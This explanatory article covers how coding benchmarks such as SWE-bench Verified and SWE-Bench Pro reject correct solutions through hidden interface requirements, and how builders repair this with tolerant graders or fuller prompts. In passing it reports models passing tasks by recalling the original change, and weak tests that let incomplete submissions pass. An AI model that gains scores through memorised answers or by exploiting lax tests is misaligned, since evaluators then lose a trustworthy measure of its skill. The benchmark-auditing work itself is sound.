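# Hidden grader requirements: making the grader tolerant or spelling out the interface in the prompt

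## Why correct solutions fail, and the two repairs

Developers use automatically graded tasks to train AI systems to write code and to measure how well they do it. The AI system receives written instructions, called the task prompt, usually along with the source code of a software project, and submits changed code. A grader, which some papers call a verifier, then decides whether the submission passes. The grader can be an ordinary program or a language model. In most of these tasks, it runs hidden tests, which are short programs that call the submitted code and check the results. The AI system never sees these tests.

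A correct solution can fail when the hidden tests depend on something the prompt leaves out, such as a function's name, arguments or file, or the wording of an error message. The interface is the set of names, locations, signatures and formats through which a grader reaches a solution. A solver who does everything the prompt asks still fails if the tests call a function by a different name. The task builder can repair this by making the grader accept any correct solution or by stating in the prompt what the grader expects.

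### How a merged change becomes a task

Most of these failures stem from where the tasks come from. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later benchmarks follow, and it took its tasks from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A user there reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". A developer answers with a "pull request", a proposed set of changes to the code, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. *SWE-bench* started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

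The AI system gets the issue text as its prompt, along with the project as it stood before the change. A script sorts the changed code by file path. Changes to files whose path contains a word like "test" become the hidden tests, and the rest become the reference solution, which benchmark papers call the gold patch. To check that each task worked, Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the reference solution and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. A submission has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed.

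Later collections build their tasks differently. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) starts from pairs of commits, which are saved states of a project, and adds a requirements list and sometimes an interface to the prompt. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) includes training tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, and uses a generated description in place of the issue. The tests still come from the original change.

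The before-and-after run shows that the solution submitted with the tests passes them, but not that another correct solution would. A developer who adds a helper function in a pull request will naturally write a test that imports it, which causes no problem for the project because the function and the test are merged together. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) gives much the same explanation, that such tests validate one specific change and were never a neutral standard for solving the problem. Maintainers and contributors also settle details in long discussions, and the prompt may include none of those details.

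Jimenez and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They removed every task whose tests, run before the fix, produced an ImportError or an AttributeError, the errors Python raises when code refers to a name that does not exist. They wrote that guessing such names "may be an impossible task even for human developers".

The filter misses some of these tasks, though. The issue in the task pylint-4551 is a request for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the pull request introduced and the issue never mentions, so many valid solutions fail on that import. The task still got into SWE-bench and later into its human-screened subset.

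A check for missing names also doesn't catch unstated values and messages. In django-16667, the issue reports that a date widget crashes when someone submits a very large year, and the hidden test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0". As *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out, the issue never specifies what to return, and the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A fix that returns them here too stops the crash but fails the test.

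### A rate limiter that fails on import

Take a small invented task. The prompt reads "limit the HTTP client to 5 requests per second", and the project has a class `Session` whose `get` method sends the requests. The developer who made the original change used a token bucket, a common device for limiting rates: tokens drip into a bucket at a steady pace, each request takes one out, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait. The bucket went into a new class, `TokenBucket`, in a new file, `client/limits.py`. The developer's test, now the hidden test, addresses that class directly:

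```python
from client.limits import TokenBucket

def test_sixth_request_is_refused():
    bucket = TokenBucket(rate=5)
    assert all(bucket.take() for _ in range(5))
    assert not bucket.take()
```

A solver who has only the prompt puts the limit inside `Session.get`. The method stores the times of the last five requests and waits until the oldest is a full second old before sending another, so the client never sends more than five requests in any one second. But the hidden test stops at its first line with an ImportError, and the grader records a failure without sending any requests.

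The same test can also pass an incorrect solution. If a submission defines a correct `TokenBucket` class in the right file but `Session.get` never uses it, the test passes even though the client's requests are still not rate-limited.

### The problem as two sets

Let V be the set of solutions that satisfy the prompt, and A the set of solutions that the grader accepts. The limit inside `Session.get` is in V but not in A, so it is a false negative, a correct solution that the grader rejects. The unused `TokenBucket` is in A but not in V, so it is a false positive, a wrong or incomplete solution that the grader accepts. A sound task has V = A, meaning that every solution that satisfies the prompt passes and every other solution fails. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, uses this as its definition of a valid task.

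A tolerant grader enlarges A, with the aim of accepting every solution that does what the prompt asks, whatever its structure or format. For the rate limiter, the builder could remove the import, send requests through `Session.get` and measure how fast they go out. The `Session.get` solution then passes, and the solution with the unused bucket fails.

A more detailed prompt shrinks V. Once the prompt requires the limit to be in a class `TokenBucket` in `client/limits.py`, the solution inside `Session.get` is no longer correct. The client behaves just as well, but the solution no longer meets the prompt's requirements, so it deserves to fail. The prompt also has to specify the `rate` argument and the `take` method with its return value, or a solver who gets the class name right will still fail.

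Either repair can leave false positives in place or add new ones. When A grows, it may take in wrong solutions along with right ones. When V shrinks because the prompt now states a requirement that no test checks, submissions that ignore the requirement become wrong but still pass. The unused bucket also still passes after the prompt repair, since the grader hasn't changed. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a gap in a real task, django-14122, which is to stop the Django framework from adding a model's default ordering fields to a database query's GROUP BY clause. The designated tests exercise only the default ordering, and they pass a patch that causes a regression when a query sets its ordering explicitly.

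The boundary of V is less clear than it looks in the picture. A token bucket that holds five tokens and starts full lets nine requests through in its first second, five at once and then one every fifth of a second. That satisfies "5 requests per second" if the phrase means an average, but not if it means a hard cap, in which case the reference solution itself falls outside V. The prompt also doesn't specify whether a sixth request should wait or raise an error.

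Aggarwal and Hu use a thought experiment to decide when a detail missing from the prompt is a defect. They imagine competent developers who work in the project and have read the prompt, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. The tests should pass every correct fix these developers would write, excluding contrived fixes and those that patch only the literal example in the issue. A missing detail is a defect only if it leaves the solver a real choice, so a test may still check things that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard exception type or a pattern the project already follows.

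### How many tasks have the defect

The first large attempt to deal with hidden requirements was to screen out the affected tasks. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers on each. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* warned them that the tests "were written with a particular solution in mind". The most common problem it named was tests that rely on a new function, variable name or error message from the reference solution that the issue does not mention or gives differently. The developers rated the issue text and the tests separately from 0 to 3. For the tests, 0 meant that they cover all possible solutions, and 2 meant that they may miss some perfectly reasonable ones.

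OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings and discarded every task with a 2 or a 3 on either scale. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that annotators flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for underspecified prompts. Together with other defects, these problems led to the removal of 68.3% of the tasks. One of the discarded tasks, scikit-learn-14520, was about a `copy` argument that has no effect. Its test requires a deprecation warning in the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. Adding that wording to the prompt, or accepting any deprecation warning that mentions `copy`, would have narrowed the gap between the prompt and the test, but OpenAI removed flawed tasks rather than repairing them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

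Those survivors were less clean than the procedure suggests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team re-checked every flag. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

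- 35.5% had narrow tests, which enforce implementation details that the prompt does not give. The import of `get_annotation` is OpenAI's example.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check functionality that the prompt never describes. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues with one function, and the prompt contains only one of them. Models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
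- 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the problems that models kept failing, which are more likely to be broken. OpenAI found 82 broken tasks, about 16% of the 500, and the total could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

Hidden requirements also favor models that have memorized the original change. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the prompt does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter appeared around version 4.1 of Django. A model working only from the prompt usually could not supply the missing name, so a pass on such a task is weak evidence of skill. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

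That recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rates of leading models had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter first read the prompts, the models' attempts and the tests, and picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Two reviews of those 286 followed:

- Investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran tests and read the surrounding code, partly to tell a detail that a solver could infer from the project's conventions from one that nobody could guess. After several independent passes a researcher made the final judgment. This pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark.
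- Five software engineers looked at each task. They formed a view from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they consulted the pipeline's analysis. The engineers' count was 249 tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The audit sorts the flaws into four categories, two of which are the February categories under new names.

| Category in July 2026 | Name in February 2026 | What goes wrong | Usual error |
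|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Narrow tests | Tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify | False negatives |
| Underspecified prompt | Wide tests | The prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and a solver could not reasonably infer | False negatives |
| Low-coverage tests | (none) | Tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass | False positives |
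| Misleading prompt | (none) | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False negatives |

A misleading prompt can leave no overlap between V and A. In one task, the prompt's examples show how to print a table-of-contents entry with one space before the first bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so any solution that follows the examples fails.

The pipeline and the engineers disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The pipeline put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, while the engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4%. One plausible reason is that the pipeline drew on traces of failed attempts, and a test that lets incomplete work through produces no failure. If so, the filter that chose the 286 tasks for closer review probably missed such tests too, and the remaining 445 got no closer review. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting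 AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published the finding without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot easily check any of this.

Aggarwal and Hu covered every task in both benchmarks by giving two language models the prompt and the tests and posing the thought experiment about competent developers. Both models judged the tests too strict in 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro. On a held-out set of tasks with known labels, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although most of that set is clear cases and none of its sound tasks come from Pro. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. That is an upper bound on the share that were correct, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks.

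A flaw's category does not determine how to repair it. For pylint-4551, a builder could specify `get_annotation` in the prompt or test the finished diagram instead of the function. For sympy-18199, a builder could add the other two issues to the prompt or remove their tests. Working on SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues changed the prompts and left the tests alone. They repaired 119 tasks whose tests had unstated requirements, mostly by adding a short statement of an exact value, string, ordering or signature. They discarded another 22, including those whose tests checked how the reference solution happened to be written, because stating that in the prompt would have given the solution away.

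## Writing the interface into the prompt

To repair the prompt, a task builder leaves the hidden tests alone and adds the details that a solver needs to pass them. The work has four steps:

1. List everything in the tests that a solution has to match, such as names, file locations, arguments, return values, exact strings and output formats.
2. Cross out whatever the project's existing code already settles.
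3. Write the rest into the prompt as signatures, which give a function's name, arguments and return value, and as descriptions of expected behaviour.
4. Check the new text against the tests and the reference solution.

The second step takes the most judgment. If a test uses a class that already exists in the project, the solver can look it up and the prompt need not mention it. Conventions are less clear-cut. By Aggarwal and Hu's standard, the prompt can leave out an exception type that every neighbouring function already raises. The prompt must include an exact error message, because two developers who follow the same convention will still word it differently.

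### The missing lines for the rate limiter

The hidden test for the rate limiter is only a few lines long, but each line depends on something the prompt leaves out.

| Line in the test | What the solver needs to know |
|---|---|
| `from client.limits import TokenBucket` | There must be a file `client/limits.py` with a class `TokenBucket` |
| `TokenBucket(rate=5)` | The class takes an argument named `rate`, in requests per second |
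| `all(bucket.take() for _ in range(5))` | `take` needs no arguments and returns a true value on success, and a new bucket already holds five tokens |
| `not bucket.take()` | On an empty bucket, `take` returns a false value instead of waiting or raising an error |

There is little to cross out here, since only the `client` package already exists. If the test also opened a `Session`, that name would need no explanation. The builder could add the rest like this:

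```text
Put the limiter in a new file, client/limits.py.

class TokenBucket(rate)
    rate: the number of requests allowed per second.
    A new bucket is full and holds `rate` tokens.

    take() -> bool
        If the bucket holds a token, removes it and returns True.
        If the bucket is empty, returns False at once, without
        waiting or raising an error.

The limit is an average. Bursts of up to `rate` requests are fine.
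```

The signature `take() -> bool` alone would not have been enough, because it allows a bucket to start either empty or full, and a bucket that starts empty fails the test on the first call.

The final line comes from the fourth step. The test doesn't need it, but without it, a solver who reads "5 requests per second" as a hard cap would think the new lines contradict the old sentence. A bucket that starts full breaks that cap.

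The added text doesn't explain how `Session.get` should use the bucket. The original sentence already requires the client to stay within the limit, and no test depends on whether `Session.get` waits or raises an error when `take` returns False, so the solver can choose either.

### Three fields written by people

*SWE-Bench Pro* applies the same idea to 1,865 tasks, with people writing the text. Each prompt has a problem statement and a requirements list, and some also have an interface field. The paper's worked example comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project to give every published book a web page.

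The problem statement reads like an ordinary GitHub issue. Open Library's BookWorm component collects book data from Amazon and ISBNdb. Some books, particularly those with only a 13-digit ISBN, end up with incomplete records. The issue proposes Google Books as a fallback source and describes the expected behavior. For instance, BookWorm should get no result when Google Books finds no match or more than one.

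The writers rewrite the original text because commit messages are often incomplete or missing. For another task, the original text was one line about enabling the import of vCard 4.0 contacts. The rewritten issue describes how the import fails, how to reproduce the failure and what should happen to unknown fields. The writers follow each project's issue template to keep the result realistic.

The requirements list is meant to remove any remaining ambiguity, and its writers base it on the tests. If a test checks for a particular log message, a requirement gives that message word for word. The Open Library task has eight requirements. One gives the pattern of the web address that BookWorm uses to stage data for import, which a solver could not otherwise know. Another restricts the Google Books fallback to requests that set both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true`. A third names the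 ten fields that the imported record must include.

*SWE-Bench Pro* runs the original tests unedited, so the interface field addresses the false negatives most directly. This optional field appears when a solution has to create or change public classes or functions. It gives the name, file, inputs, outputs and a short description of each one.

In the Open Library task, one interface entry is the function `process_google_book`, which turns Google's reply into an Open Library record and returns `None` if it can't. According to the problem statement, BookWorm should get no result when there are several matches, but "no result" could also mean an empty dictionary or an exception. The interface specifies `None`, along with the function's name and location.

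Human reviewers also checked whether each test was relevant to the task description and not too broad. They dropped tests that failed this check, and dropped the whole task if no tests were left.

OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which shows that the prompts were still incomplete after all this effort. Someone who reads a long test file and writes down what it depends on can easily miss a return value or the order of a list.

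### Automatic extraction

*SWE-rebench V2* builds 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages without having people check each one. In a diagnostic study, seven models attempted 300 of the tasks, and some attempts failed because the tests relied on names that the prompt did not give. The paper calls this problem "implicit naming". To address it, the paper uses a language model to extract the interface from the original change, so that users of the dataset can add it to the prompt.

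The model receives instructions to work in this order:

1. Find the functions and classes that the change introduces.
2. Find the existing ones whose signatures changed significantly, meaning that their arguments changed and not just their indentation.
3. Keep those that the new test code explicitly calls.

The instructions also list things to ignore, including type aliases, enums, simple data holders, constants, flags, small configuration values and internal helpers that the tests don't use directly. The model should also skip constructors that only support another interface already on the list. If nothing qualifies, it returns a fixed sentence saying that the change introduces no new interfaces.

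Each remaining item gets the same fields as in SWE-Bench Pro. For the rate limiter, an entry would look roughly like this:

```text
Method: TokenBucket.take(self)
Location: client/limits.py
Inputs: none
Outputs: True if a token was available, False if the bucket was empty
Description: Takes one token from the bucket. Call it before each request.
```

The third instruction makes this list narrower than the one in *SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers every public class and function that the reference solution created or changed, whether or not a test uses it. With the narrower list, a solver has to match fewer names, and the prompt reveals less about the original design.

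However, the list of things to ignore can also lead the model to omit details that solvers need. The `TokenBucket` constructor only sets up the bucket for `take`, so the model may well leave it out. A solver who then names the constructor's argument `per_second` instead of `rate` fails with a TypeError. The model could also leave out an exception class, because a test that checks for an error mentions the class without calling it.

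Among the tasks in the first section, the method should catch `get_annotation` in pylint-4551, a new function that the tests call. It would probably miss the hidden requirement in django-16667, the string "0-0-0", because that string is a return value of existing code and a bug fix of this kind usually changes no signatures. An extractor that looks only for interfaces needs a second pass for exact values and messages.

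*SWE-rebench V2* also has a model label each task as clean or as having one of seven problems, including implicit naming. Five models each solved 26% to 34% of the sampled clean tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 4% to 8% of the sampled problem tasks. But the comparison combines all seven problems, which include vague specifications and essential information behind external links, so it doesn't show how much missing names matter.

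The interface list matters even more for the dataset's roughly 120,000 additional tasks with no linked issue. The model that writes their descriptions is instructed not to mention file names or symbols, to avoid giving away the solution. A description that follows those instructions therefore leaves out the names the solver needs to use.

### Tasks made by removing code

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the extraction problem by starting with a working Python project and one of its test files. They delete the feature that the tests exercise and ask the AI system to write it again.

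To decide what to delete, the pipeline runs the tests and records which functions call which. A language model then sorts the objects that the test file imports into those the test is about and those that only support it. The pipeline follows the recorded calls from the tested objects and removes the code it reaches, except for functions also used by a separate set of tests, which cover other features and must keep passing. It also checks that the supporting utilities are still available to the hidden tests.

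The first two steps of the repair therefore happen together. The tested objects go into the prompt, while the supporting ones stay in the project, where the solver can find them. For each tested object, the prompt gives the file path, the signature and the docstring (a comment that describes what a function does). If there is no docstring, a model writes one from the code.

The model sorts imports fairly accurately. Experts labelled 605 imports and found that 158 were tested objects. The model identified 89% of those, and 81% of the imports it picked were correct.

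These prompts average 4,818 words for the tasks set in an existing project, compared with 195 words in SWE-bench. Much of the length comes from the size of the missing features, which average 790 lines and 29 functions. A builder who has to specify every tested function and its behaviour ends up writing something closer to technical documentation than to a bug report.

In a harder version of the benchmark, the solver gets no existing code and has to write the feature from scratch, so the prompt has to supply every name. The solver must also put the code in a package called `agent_code` and make each required class and function available at the package's top level, so that the tests can find them all in one place.

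Zhou and colleagues overstate their method when they say it guarantees that a correct implementation will pass, because a docstring can leave out a value that a test checks. They had a senior engineer revise the prompts of a 30-task subset, and the results barely changed. Gemini 3 Pro solved three tasks with either version, while GPT-5.1-Codex went from five to six. But the models solved so few tasks that the comparison could easily miss faulty prompts among the unsolved ones.

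Another way to handle faulty prompts is to check each one and discard the task if it fails. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark that tests whether coding agents foresee defects in their own changes. A model wrote each prompt from a pull request's title, description and code. The prompt had to describe the intended behaviour without prescribing the original implementation or revealing the later defect, and it had to contain enough detail for an agent to pass the original task's tests. The check discarded about 40% of the candidate tasks, leaving 492 of 815. Some of the discarded tasks might have been usable if their prompts had been rewritten.

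### What the added text does to scores

One experiment in *SWE-Bench Pro* removes the requirements and the interface, leaving only the problem statement. Each run had a limit of 50 turns and $2.

| Model | Full prompt | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost roughly two thirds of their passes. The paper attributes the drop to false negatives, because agents submit more varied solutions without the extra text and the tests accept only a narrow set of them.

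That is probably part of the reason, but the experiment can't show how large a part, because the requirements also help the solver write correct code. They identify the files that need changing, cases that are easy to forget, and how the new code should fit into the old. Without this help, an agent may write a broken solution that correctly fails the tests, and the experiment counts this the same way as a correct solution with the wrong function name.

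An agent may also submit nothing, in which case the run can't be a false negative. In the paper's analysis of failures under the same limits, GPT-5 submitted no solution in 394 of its 541 failed runs, mostly because of trouble with its tools. If an agent with a shorter prompt spends more of its budget looking for the right file, more runs will end without a submission.

The experiment also removes the interface and the requirements together. A third version of the prompt, with the interface but no requirements, would show how much of the loss comes from missing names alone.

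To separate false negatives from lost guidance, someone would have to grade the same submissions again with a tolerant grader. The paper's section on limitations comes close to this idea when it says that the ideal would be verifiers able to check any valid solution. For GPT-5, the full comparison would have four results, two of which the paper supplies:

| | Benchmark's own tests | Tolerant grader |
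|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 25.9% | *c* |
| Problem statement only | 8.4% | *d* |

Under a tolerant grader, names and formats no longer matter, so *c* − *d* measures the loss of guidance. What remains of the 17.5-point drop comes from the extra correct solutions that the benchmark's tests reject when the prompt is short:

17.5 = (*c* − *d*) + [(*d* − 8.4) − (*c* − 25.9)]

Suppose the tolerant grader passed 28% of the full-prompt runs (*c*) and 20% of the short-prompt runs (*d*). Lost guidance would then account for 8 points and false negatives for 9.5. The paper's explanation would be right if *d* came out close to *c*, but if *d* stayed near 8.4%, the short prompt would mostly be producing bad solutions. Regrading only the short-prompt submissions would give *d*, the most informative missing number, but *c* is also needed because the tests may reject some correct full-prompt solutions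 too.

The tolerant grader would have to apply the same standard to both groups, and the natural choice is the problem statement. In the Open Library task, a solver who sees only that statement would probably fall back to Google Books whenever Amazon has no result. The requirements in the full prompt allow the fallback only when the request sets two particular options. A grader that enforced these requirements would mark the solution wrong and count the failure as lost guidance, even though the solution satisfies the problem statement.

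In a smaller experiment with newer models from late 2025, Zhou and colleagues removed the function signatures and file paths from the 30-task subset. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from three solved tasks to one, and GPT-5.1-Codex from six to five. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clear interfaces are critical, but a difference of one or two tasks is weak evidence. GPT-5.1-Codex's loss is no bigger than its gain from the engineer's revisions.

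In the five tasks that GPT-5.1-Codex still solved, it must have got the function names elsewhere, because tests that import a function by name can't pass unless the solution uses that name. It may have worked the names out from the remaining text and code, or remembered them from the public project. If it remembered them, the experiment understates how much an interface helps on code that a model has never seen.

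Patel and colleagues tested five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in a related experiment that does not repeat the SWE-Bench Pro one. Each task pairs an original change with a later fix for a defect that the change introduced. The models fixed an average of 91.2% of the defects when the prompt described them. When the models had only the original task, their code passed an average of 27.6% of the tests for the same defects. The two conditions differ in other ways, since models given the description also start from a later version of the project and have only the defect to fix. But maintainers had confirmed these defects by fixing them, so most of the failures were presumably real bugs, not correct work that the tests rejected. A missing requirement can therefore make a model fail many tests even when the tests are fair.

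GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would cope with the short prompts. A stronger model may infer more from the surrounding code, which would partly make up for the missing guidance, but it still couldn't deduce an arbitrary class name.

### One space or two

Adding text to a prompt also creates a chance to get it wrong. The SWE-Bench Pro task about tables of contents is a good example, because its prompt is very precise. It describes how a method called `TocEntry.to_markdown()` should turn an entry into text, down to the individual spaces, and gives examples. In the comparison below, a dot stands for each space before the first bar:

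```text
Example in the prompt:   "·| Chapter 1 | 1"
Value in the test:       "··| Chapter 1 | 1"
```

OpenAI found the same difference in the task's other examples, including one for an entry that has a title and no page number.

Giving a wrong example is worse than leaving the format out. A solver with no example might look at how the project already prints these entries and use two spaces, but a solver who follows a wrong example will fail. Only a solver who ignores the prompt could pass, so training on the task would reward ignoring instructions.

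Proofreading is unlikely to catch an error like this, since web pages normally display several spaces in a row as one. OpenAI had to write out the word "space" in brackets to make the difference visible. A more reliable check is to run every example in the prompt against the reference solution and compare the results character by character. The reference solution passes the hidden tests, so it prints two spaces here, and the comparison would have revealed the error. Copying the examples from the reference solution's output is safer still.

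The same check shows that the test and the reference solution agree, so the builder should correct the prompt by adding the missing space. Changing the test to require one space would make the reference solution fail.

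## What a fuller prompt gives away

Adding text to the prompt has drawbacks even when every line is correct. The text can reveal the design of the reference solution, do part of the solver's work, and make the prompt one that few developers would send to a coding agent. A single line rarely has all three effects to the same degree. For instance, the exact wording of a new error message reveals nothing about the design, but hardly anyone would specify it when asking for a bug fix.

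### Five kinds of added text

The hidden tests came with one particular solution, so prompt text that helps a solver pass them tends to describe that solution. The table ranks five kinds of text from least to most revealing, with example lines a builder might add to the rate-limiter prompt.

| Added text | Example | What the solver no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | A refused request raises an error that reads "rate limit exceeded" | Only the wording, which was arbitrary |
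| Entry-point name | Callers set the limit with `Session(max_per_second=5)` | What callers type |
| File to edit | The change belongs in `client/session.py` | Where the project sends its requests |
| Internal helper | `Session.get` asks a new class, `Limiter`, before it sends anything | How to divide the work |
| Algorithm | Keep the times of the last five requests, and wait until the oldest is a second old | Almost everything except the typing |

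The order is only rough, because one name can reveal several things. `TokenBucket` is an internal helper, but its name also reveals the algorithm to anyone who knows the term. The lines added to fix the rate-limiter prompt revealed the algorithm this way, even though they didn't describe how a bucket refills. A neutral name like `Limiter` would reveal less, but the builder would have to edit the test that imports `TokenBucket`.

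According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, its requirements never include specific code and "don't leak solutions". Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, also writes on its page about *SWE-Bench Pro* that the requirements preserve "the core technical challenge". The paper's own example only partly supports this. Of the eight requirements in the Open Library task, six name a file, and some go further:

- A function called `stage_from_google_books` has to save its results with `Batch.add_items`, which is an internal call.
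- The tuple `STAGED_SOURCES` in `openlibrary/core/imports.py` has to include `"google_books"`, which is very nearly a line of the solution.
- A script for batch imports has to use `stage_bookworm_metadata` in place of its old Amazon-only logic.

Only two of the eight items on the list leave the structure of the code completely open. One lists the fields of an imported record, and the other requires the code to give a warning and import nothing when Google Books returns several matches. The list contains no function bodies, so the claim holds if "solution" means finished code. But a solver who reads it knows four files to change and some of the calls to put in them.

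Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, measured how much information of this sort helps a coding agent. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a third collection, SWE-bench-Live, and extracted five kinds of information from the reference solutions and tests. Then they added one kind at a time to the prompt. On Pro and Live, this was the order from most to least helpful, with the second and third about equal:

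1. the hidden tests for the change, with the command that runs them
2. the chain of function calls that leads to the fault
3. the function calls that the reference solution adds or modifies
4. the places that the reference solution edits
5. the existing tests that have to keep passing

On Verified, the places to edit moved up to second. With all five in the prompt, every model in that experiment solved at least 97% of the tasks on each benchmark it was tested on, so a prompt can include so much that it leaves the model almost nothing to solve.

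Li and colleagues also checked how much of this an agent finds by itself. It found 75% of the files that the reference solution edits, but only 42% of the functions in the calls that the solution adds or modifies. Naming a file therefore gives away less than it seems to, since the agent usually finds the file anyway. The agent may miss some functions because they are hard to find, but another correct solution may not need them at all, so a prompt that names them reveals a choice the original developer made.

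A solver who knows the names and files still has to write working code, which is the best reply to the complaint about leakage. In September 2025, the best model on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the tasks with the full prompt, so the added text clearly didn't give away the whole solution. This is a good defence of including entry points and file names, but it doesn't do much to justify naming an algorithm, because choosing one may be the hardest part of the task.

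### Requirements that no test checks

A requirement can also reveal part of the design without helping anyone pass the tests. The SWE-Bench Pro requirements were written from the reference solution as well as the tests, so they can include details of the solution that no test depends on.

An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks found that this happens frequently, and the auditor called it "requirements inflation". In the task tutanota-09c277, for example, the tests cover the core functionality but not the extra implementation details in the requirements. The verdicts came from Anthropic's model Claude, so they are weaker evidence than a check by engineers would be.

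The engineers OpenAI used counted low-coverage tests, but their count doesn't show how common inflation is. They were looking for tests that let incomplete features through and may not have considered an untested class name a problem.

If the audit is right, though, it weakens the case for the requirements list. The prompt has to include any name that a test imports, whatever it reveals, but including a name that no test uses reveals the design without any benefit. It also adds false positives, because a solver who ignores that name still passes.

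Wanted behaviour can go untested too. In another task from the audit, NodeBB-a91721, users should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. This requirement is the point of the change, so the builder should write a test for it rather than delete it. The builder can usually delete an untested line about internal structure.

Untested requirements are a problem well beyond SWE-Bench Pro. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for them in five benchmarks, three of which their developers had designed specifically to avoid weak tests. For each submission that passed, the procedure was roughly this:

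1. An agent breaks the prompt into separate requirements and notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover.
2. It reads the submission and writes new tests for requirements that the submission may violate.
3. It keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it.
4. A second agent, which goes by the prompt and not by the reference solution, rejects any test that demands something the prompt doesn't ask for.

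Of 4,487 passing submissions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests, which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One of the failures comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks. The prompt requires array slices that can run backwards, but the benchmark's tests only copy values in from a separate array. One submission passed those tests but failed when a program assigned an array to its own reverse, because it overwrote elements it still had to read.

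Language models also made these judgments, but each judgment comes with a test that anyone can run. The count includes requirements that the prompt only implies, so some failures don't break an explicit instruction.

### The git clone that writes outside its folder

The solver doesn't have to think of any detail that the prompt already gives. *SWE-Bench Pro* acknowledges this and describes its evaluation as a test of implementing a change, not of resolving ambiguity. The worry is that this leaves out a large part of a developer's job, which is working out unstated requirements.

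A small experiment by jonathanpgabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, shows the difficulty. The author asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal clone of Git, the program that most software projects use to record saved states of their code. The clone passed a set of simple tests that Codex had written, but a closer look turned up four problems. In two cases the clone violated the instructions, including one about how to restore files when a user switches branches. The third problem was a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the clone let users commit and modify files outside the project's folder, so a command meant for one project could change unrelated files on the same computer.

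The instructions never mention files outside the folder, which leaves the builder with a choice:

- **Leave the property untested.** A program that can damage other people's files passes.
- **Test it without stating it.** By the author's own standard for auditing benchmarks, this test is too strict.
- **State it and test it.** The grading is fair, but the prompt now warns the solver about the very thing it overlooked.

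If the builder spells out every side effect and edge case in the prompt, the author argues, the task comes down to "simple instruction following and implementation ability". The author advises leaving some requirements out, especially those that would be obvious to a human developer, and seeing which assumptions the agents fail to make.

To show that there would still be something to measure, the author ran GPT-5.2-Codex on the task "a couple times" at a very high reasoning setting, with updated tests. It did better than GPT-5 mini on average but still allowed changes outside the folder in 75% of the runs. A rate of exactly 75% requires at least four runs. If this happened in three of four runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 99%. The experiment shows that a fairly strong model can miss the property, but it provides almost no information about how often, and newer models may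 do better.

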